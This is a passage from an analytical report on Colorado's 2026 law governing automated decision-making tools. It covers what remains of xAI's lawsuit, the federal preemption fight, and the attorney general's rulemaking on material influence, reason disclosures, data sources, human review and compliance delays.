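Little has happened in the case since the repeal. As of November 16, 2026, the docket showed no amended complaint or request for an injunction, and its latest entry was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2. xAI has not necessarily given up, because its deadline will not start to run until the rules are final. McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law.

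### How much of the lawsuit is left

xAI wrote its complaint against provisions that mostly no longer exist.

| xAI's claim | What it attacked in the 2024 law | What remains in the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and disclose its risks | Developers document their tools' uses, known risks and limitations |
| Interstate commerce | Coverage of any use that affects a Colorado resident, wherever it happens | Developers based elsewhere can still have duties |
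| Vagueness | Terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" | Different terms, some of them undefined, such as "commercially reasonable" |
| Equal protection | The exception for increasing diversity or redressing past discrimination | Neither the definition nor the exception; older discrimination laws apply |

Colorado's changes weakened the equal-protection claim the most. The Justice Department's version also relied on duties to monitor tools and assess their risks, which Colorado has repealed. To revive the argument, the department would have to challenge liability under ordinary discrimination law or show that the new law increases that liability in an unconstitutional way.

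A free-speech claim could continue against the documentation required of developers, but courts are generally more willing to accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product than requirements to express an opinion. The commerce claim may survive the repeal better, since a vendor with no office in Colorado can still have duties when it sells to employers there. However, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on pork sales merely because it affected farmers in other states.

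xAI would also have to show that the new law applies to it. Its complaint emphasized that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up loan approvals. Under the 2026 law, xAI could probably take Grok out of coverage by not offering it for such decisions and forbidding them in its use policy. If it wants to keep those customers, it has a stronger basis for suing.

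### One national standard

The Gazette, Sengenberger and the FTC all object to a patchwork of state rules. The Gazette would prefer Congress to act, and notes that Polis and Trump have said the same.

A company that sells hiring software nationally has reason to agree, because state requirements differ. Colorado will require an offer of human review where commercially reasonable, while California's rules can require an opt-out. Connecticut lets courts weigh an employer's bias testing in its favor, and Arnold & Porter reports that Texas narrowed its law to require intent for a discrimination claim. The company can build one product that meets the strictest state's rules, but that state's legislature then in effect regulates customers in every other state.

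The argument supports a federal law that sets rules more than it supports a federal ban on state rules with nothing to replace them. If Congress required notices and human review nationwide, a renter in Wyoming would gain the rights that a renter in Colorado is about to get. A ban alone would leave both renters with whatever protections older laws provide.

In 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 against an effort to block state AI laws. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that Trump backed a renewed attempt later that year. In the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to refuse. The White House released a national legislative framework in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes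 in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. By early December, Congress did not appear to have passed a law overriding Colorado's.

The Gazette was wrong to describe the December 2025 executive order as "blocking states" from imposing their own AI regulations, because a president can use such an order to direct federal agencies but not to repeal a state statute. Besides instructing the FTC, Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to JD Supra's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*, he also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and, as far as the law allows, to make states that have them ineligible for certain federal funds. The possible loss of those funds could give Colorado a reason to retreat further even if no court finds a conflict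 with federal law.

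## The fight over the attorney general's rules

Much of what the 2026 law will require depends on phrases that lawmakers left open, such as "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable." Lawmakers told the attorney general to write rules on the disclosure after an adverse outcome and on the rights to correction and human review, and allowed the office to write rules on the rest of the law. From the summer of 2026, trade groups and consumer advocates fought over these rules instead of the statute.

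### From the first draft to adoption

Attorney General Phil Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and published a first draft of the rules on August 11. According to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, comments that arrived by September 4 could shape a revised draft, which the office planned to circulate by September 23. The office issued the revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

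At the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups asked for changes, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In the US Chamber of Commerce's written comments, Crenshaw argued that parts of the interim draft go beyond the statute and are infeasible, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed comments the same day that called the proposed rules a positive step. But EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would still let deployers "avoid responsibility" for harm.

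Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted final rules on November 19, 43 days before the law takes effect. Their adoption appears to have started the 28-day period in which xAI can ask for an injunction. That period ends on December 17 if the court counts from November 19.

The August and October drafts show what the two sides were fighting over, though the final rules may differ from them in places.

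### When a score counts as an influence

The law's duties apply only if a tool's output materially influences a decision, so a narrow definition of that phrase would weaken every other right. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law, which Weiser heads, asked the public to choose between two tests.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is too minor to count if | It had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact on the outcome | It was not a "substantial factor" |
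| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count, if the others played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence that helps the company | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, or applied a documented cutoff | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

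Both tests start with the presumption that a tool's output influenced the decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it for screening, and it agreed with the outcome. The company can then offer evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a recruiter in Colorado Springs sees that a tool has scored an applicant 41 out of 100. The recruiter then reads the whole résumé, finds the experience thin and rejects the applicant. The presumption applies because the low score and the rejection agree. Under Standard 1, the employer would struggle to rebut it because the recruiter saw the score before recording any judgment. Under Standard 2, the employer could cite the résumé and the recruiter's authority and experience. If that succeeded, the applicant would have no right under this law to a disclosure, a correction or a review.

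Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, concluded that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to stay outside the law's scope. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, asked for a stronger version of Standard 2 in its comment, *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. The department chose Standard 2 for the interim draft, and Crenshaw welcomed the choice.

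The advocates' complaint about avoiding responsibility is strongest against Standard 2, which treats reading other evidence as a sign of independent judgment. The University of Washington experiment suggests this is a weak sign, since participants who had the résumés still followed a biased system. Standard 1 would have rewarded employers for having recruiters form an opinion before seeing the score, which is a better safeguard. Standard 2 also moves Colorado closer to California's narrower test.

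The Chamber objected mainly to the third condition of the presumption, that the tool's output and the outcome agree. Crenshaw wrote that it "conflates correlation with causation," because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds.

The statistical point is sound. Suppose a recruiter rejects 90% of applicants, a tool gives 90% of all applicants a low score, and the recruiter looks at the scores but ignores them. If the scores are unrelated to the recruiter's decisions, 90% of the rejected applicants will still have a low score, and the presumption will apply to all of those low-scoring applicants.

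A presumption determines who has to produce the evidence, and here the employer has nearly all of it. An applicant cannot know what the recruiter read, or in what order. Deleting the third condition by itself would also broaden the presumption, because it would then cover decisions that went against the tool's output. The Chamber wanted to replace the condition with a test based on the decision-maker's authority, knowledge and independent review.

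The final rule may have given the Chamber less than it wanted. As Staney quotes it, the rule presumes influence when a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process." In Staney's summary, if a recruiter saw the score, the state assumes it mattered. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the decision-maker, such as what other material they considered, how much time they had and whether they had the power to overrule the tool. If the condition about agreement is gone, more employers will need this evidence than under the drafts.

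### Fixed cutoffs and small differences in price

Crenshaw also asked the department to exempt tools that only apply criteria people set in advance, because such tools exercise no discretion. The August draft clearly covered some of these tools. In one of its examples, an organization that helps people with home-buying costs uses a tool to check whether their income exceeds $75,000. Even though an employee reviews the result, the organization must send a full disclosure to anyone it turns down.

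Under the interim draft, a consistently applied cutoff counted as evidence against material influence, so the Chamber had reason to complain that the examples were inconsistent with the test. But an exemption would remove the right to correction for the kind of factual mistake that right handles best. If the tool misreads an income of $57,000 as $75,100, the applicant loses the grant because of that error.

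The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked for "a clear materiality threshold" for prices and routine operational decisions in comments filed in July, before the first draft of the rules (CCIA, 2026). It argued that a large number of notices about low-stakes decisions, each with a right to request human review, would leave fewer resources for people who had lost a job or been turned down for one.

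The law already excludes some low-stakes matters and price differences that are unlikely to limit anyone's access. But the August draft gives CCIA's argument some support. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a $2,500 deposit when others have paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for an apartment of the same size. The draft requires a disclosure regardless of whether the difference affected the tenant's ability to rent, even though an extra $1,000 could keep some families from moving in and make no difference to others.

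### What a rejected person must be told

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, restoring the explanation whose loss Samayoa complained about in Westword. A letter citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would have met this requirement, but one citing internal standards or policies would not.

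When a reason rested on a score or an inference, the draft would require the company to disclose the score or identify the inference, and to name the personal data behind it. The company would also have to disclose any factor that led to automatic denial and any missing information it needed to make a decision. Under the draft, a company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. The federal consumer bureau had taken a similar position on opaque credit models in the circular it withdrew in 2025, and Colorado's draft extended the principle to jobs and housing.

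The accountant in Pueblo shows how much this could change.

| | What the 2026 law clearly requires | What the August draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| The first letter | A description of the decision and the tool's role | The principal reasons, including the supposed three-year gap and the dates behind it |
| The tool's output | No clear right to see it | The accountant's score and, on request, the 212th-place ranking |
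| After the date is corrected | No duty to change the ranking | A repeat of the decision process with the right date, and the result |
| Human review | No deadline | An acknowledgment within 10 days and a decision, with reasons, within 45 |

The accountant would learn of the mistake from the first letter, as under the 2024 law. The 52-year-old in Denver might learn that their degree date had counted against their application. That letter would not include a comparison of older and younger applicants, but it would give a lawyer a reason to ask for one.

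The renter in Aurora might gain much less because of an exception. A company that must send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act could also use it as the state disclosure. The company would have to add information about the tool and the person's rights, but not the principal reasons for the decision that the state would otherwise require. A notice based on a tenant-screening report tells the renter which company supplied the report and how to dispute it, but generally does not give the landlord's reasons. The draft applies the same exception to an employer that rejects 77 of 87 applicants with the help of a consumer report. The rule would not restore to people in that position what the op-ed said was lost.

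The draft also allows quite general reasons. "The applicant's health condition information" counts as specific enough, so someone whose file contains an outdated diagnosis would not learn from the letter which condition mattered. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, filed two days before the hearing, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that people need to be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

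Industry lawyers attacked the additions more than the principal-reasons rule itself. SIFMA (2026) listed rules that it thought exceeded the attorney general's authority, including those on inferences, scores, automatic denials and missing information. It did not list the principal-reasons rule, perhaps because financial companies already give such reasons under federal credit law.

An employer could still challenge that rule. The 2024 law required disclosure of the principal reasons for a rejection and the 2026 law does not, which suggests that lawmakers meant to drop the requirement. The department can answer that the legislature told it to clarify the disclosure, and that describing a tool's role in a rejection means little without the reason for it. The employer's argument looks at least as strong, because the change in wording was so plain.

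### Data sources by name

A rejected person can also ask what data the tool used. The statute requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of the data. The August draft required them to name each source, including particular data brokers, courts, schools, employers and social media companies. If a company bought data through an intermediary, it had to name both the intermediary and the original source.

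In the renter's case, a company allowed to name only categories of sources might write "public records," while one required to name the sources themselves would list the court and the broker that passed on the eviction filing. The renter could then ask the broker to fix the record before another landlord bought it. Correcting only the first landlord's file would leave the mistake in the broker's records.

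The Chamber wanted companies to disclose categories of data instead of naming every source. Crenshaw argued that tracing every source may be impossible for companies that handle many applications, and could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. He also argued that the statute would not need to mention categories if companies had to name every source. That reading is strained, because the category of a piece of data, such as eviction history, is a different fact from its source, such as a county court.

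The Chamber had a stronger case when it objected to the interim draft's presumption that a company knows where its vendor's data came from. The statute requires these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. A landlord with no access to a vendor's contracts should not have to prove that it doesn't know the data's source.

The work may also be smaller than the Chamber feared. The August draft required companies to show this information as soon as someone followed a link, and barred them from requiring proof of identity first. That suggests one standard page for each tool, listing everything the tool draws on. The page would be fairly cheap to maintain, but it might not tell the renter which of the listed sources had reported the eviction.

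### Access to scores and inferences

The August draft gave people a separate right to all the specific personal data used in the decision. It defined personal data to include both the inputs and the tool's inferences about a person, such as its final ranking, score or prediction. The interim draft kept this definition and confirmed that people can correct facts but not scores.

Crenshaw asked the department to require disclosure of only the categories of data behind a score, arguing that the scores themselves could help competitors reverse-engineer a model. This is a real risk for a simple model. A formula that adds ten weighted factors to a constant has 11 unknown numbers, and a competitor could calculate them all from the inputs and exact scores of 11 sufficiently different applicants. A complex model would take far more data to reverse-engineer, and one applicant's score reveals very little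 about either kind.

Federal law already requires lenders to disclose the credit scores they use to turn people down. The Chamber's argument about fraud-scoring models is even weaker, because the 2026 law excludes fraud prevention from the decisions it covers.

Under the Chamber's version, the accountant could get an answer as short as "employment history" and would not be able to tell whether the tool misread that history or read it correctly and gave it little weight.

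The interim draft also covered data that the company does not hold. Within 15 days, the company would have to list every third party that has the relevant data, the categories each one holds, and how to exercise rights with each. The Chamber asked for 45 days and wanted companies to name only the third party that supplied them directly. The longer deadline seems reasonable for a company with many vendors. But if companies named only their direct supplier, the renter would have to trace a false record from one company to the next.

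The August draft made some corrections easier to win. If a company had obtained data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the word of the person it described would be enough to establish that the data was wrong. A renter wrongly linked to a stranger's eviction record could establish the error by saying so, unless the landlord had documents to support the record. If the renter then asked for reconsideration, the landlord would have to repeat the decision process.

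### Who may review a decision, and how

The August draft filled in the statute's definition of meaningful human review with rules about the reviewer:

- The reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under the person who did, "whenever feasible."
- The reviewer needs training in the subject and in the information the tool considered, and must be free from steering by upper management and from retaliation.
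- Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.
- The company must keep records of who reviewed the decision, what evidence they had and why they upheld or changed it.

Crenshaw objected that the statute requires only "a trained individual with the authority to override the decision." This description omits much of the statute's definition, including the duty not to default to the output.

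SIFMA made the narrower complaint that a reviewer's competence and authority should matter more than organizational separation. If the owner of the 12-person property manager in Grand Junction made the original decision, any other reviewer in the company would be the owner's employee. "Whenever feasible" would probably excuse the company from finding an independent reviewer, but the draft has no such exception to its ban on management steering the review. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce that ban in a company that small.

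An independent reviewer would help when the first decision-maker is defending a mistake, but independence would do less to reduce the score's influence on the reviewer. The draft did not say whether the ban on automated help means hiding the original score from the reviewer, which the experiments suggest would be useful.

The draft also explained when a company may refuse a review as commercially unreasonable. The company would bear the burden of proof and would have to weigh the harm to the person against factors such as its size, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers. Review would be presumed reasonable if the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The draft treated housing as such a need but did not say whether a job is one.

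The workload depends mostly on how many people ask for a review. Suppose an employer rejects 40,000 applicants a year and each review takes an hour, including the written reasons. If 1% ask, the reviews take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. If 11.7% ask, as in Medicare Advantage, they take 4,680 hours, or a little over two full-time jobs. Neither workload looks impossible for an employer of that size, though a small company might need outside help to find a reviewer who understands the tool.

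SIFMA supported the 45-day limit on responses, which suggests that at least some large companies could meet it. It argued that another rule, which would require companies to suspend the adverse outcome "where possible" during a correction or review, exceeds the attorney general's authority. Suspending a lease termination for 45 days is straightforward, but an employer that kept a vacancy open for every rejected applicant who asked for a review might never fill it. The draft does not explain whether "where possible" would excuse the employer from keeping the vacancy open.

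Despite this detail, one example in the draft would allow a very thin review. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and a tool rejects the application. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score is below the limit, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. The statute requires reviewers to consider the available relevant primary evidence, so the example seems to require less than the law does. It supports the argument of advocates who fear that companies will use the rules to avoid responsibility.

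The 52-year-old in Denver could get more than that, but only by giving the right reason. The draft calls for reviewing further evidence when a request suggests that the tool considered the wrong factors, so an applicant who objects to the use of graduation dates would qualify. An applicant who only asks for another look might just get a check confirming that the software was working.

### Whether vendors must reveal that they did not test

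In the notice that accompanied the draft, the attorney general asked whether developers should have to disclose how they tested a tool and what they found, or state that they did no testing. The question matters to the critics who wanted impact assessments back.

Such a rule would weaken the statute's incentive for vendors not to look for risks. A vendor that had to tell employers "we have not tested this tool for bias" would probably lose some sales to one that had tested. Vendors would then have a reason to test, even without the assessments that lawmakers repealed.

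The August draft contained no such duty, although the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* listed testing among the subjects that its developer rules would require companies to disclose. The draft suggested that developers tell customers how to monitor a tool, including by collecting and analyzing aggregate data. An employer could use such instructions to compare older and younger applicants, but the draft did not require it to.

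### Twelve months' grace

AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, complained that companies would not see final rules until the last quarter of 2026, although both the rules and the law were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. SIFMA asked the state to delay enforcement by a year, to January 1, 2028. The Chamber wanted duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after publication. Failing that, it wanted a grace period or staged dates.

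The department responded in a cover letter to the interim draft, promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that the promise does not define such violations or bind future enforcement.

The Chamber's fallback was to write the promise into the rules, which would give companies something firmer to plan around. Delaying only the rules by twelve months would be of doubtful benefit, since the statute would still take effect on January 1 and companies would have to obey its vague terms without the detail the rules would provide.

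Companies already have the 60-day cure period, and the April court order protects them for now. Another year's delay could leave an applicant rejected in 2027 with only the description of the decision and the tool's role that the statute clearly requires.

Crenshaw also fairly faulted the department for publishing no estimate of what the rules would cost. The forecasts that business groups used against the 2024 law did not cover its replacement, so no proper estimate supports claims that the new rules are affordable or ruinous. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication in the state register.

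### What the objections do to the word "workable"

In May, before any draft rules existed, the Colorado Technology Association called the 2026 law workable. Liz Peetz of Comcast had asked whether companies could comply with the disclosures, and the answer depended partly on the rules. After the draft appeared in August, the law firm Seyfarth wrote in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the rules "Create More Operational Work than the Statutes Suggest." Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, written for employers, described them as going "well beyond the statute."

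The fullest objections came from trade groups other than those that had praised the law. The US Chamber is separate from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose president sat on the governor's working group. The national associations CCIA, SIFMA and AFSA did not negotiate the compromise. Neither did NetChoice (2026), which represents large internet companies and asked for flexible compliance standards. The objections show that a company could reasonably support the statute and oppose rules that make it more expensive to follow, but not that Colorado's own business groups had changed their minds.

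The advocates were similarly divided. The ACLU of Colorado and other state groups had testified for the bill, while EPIC had criticized it on the day Polis signed it. In their first comments, filed in July, EPIC (2026) and its partners urged the department to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text." That request partly supports the Chamber's case, because an attorney general can settle what an unclear phrase means, but it is up to lawmakers to close a gap they left on purpose.
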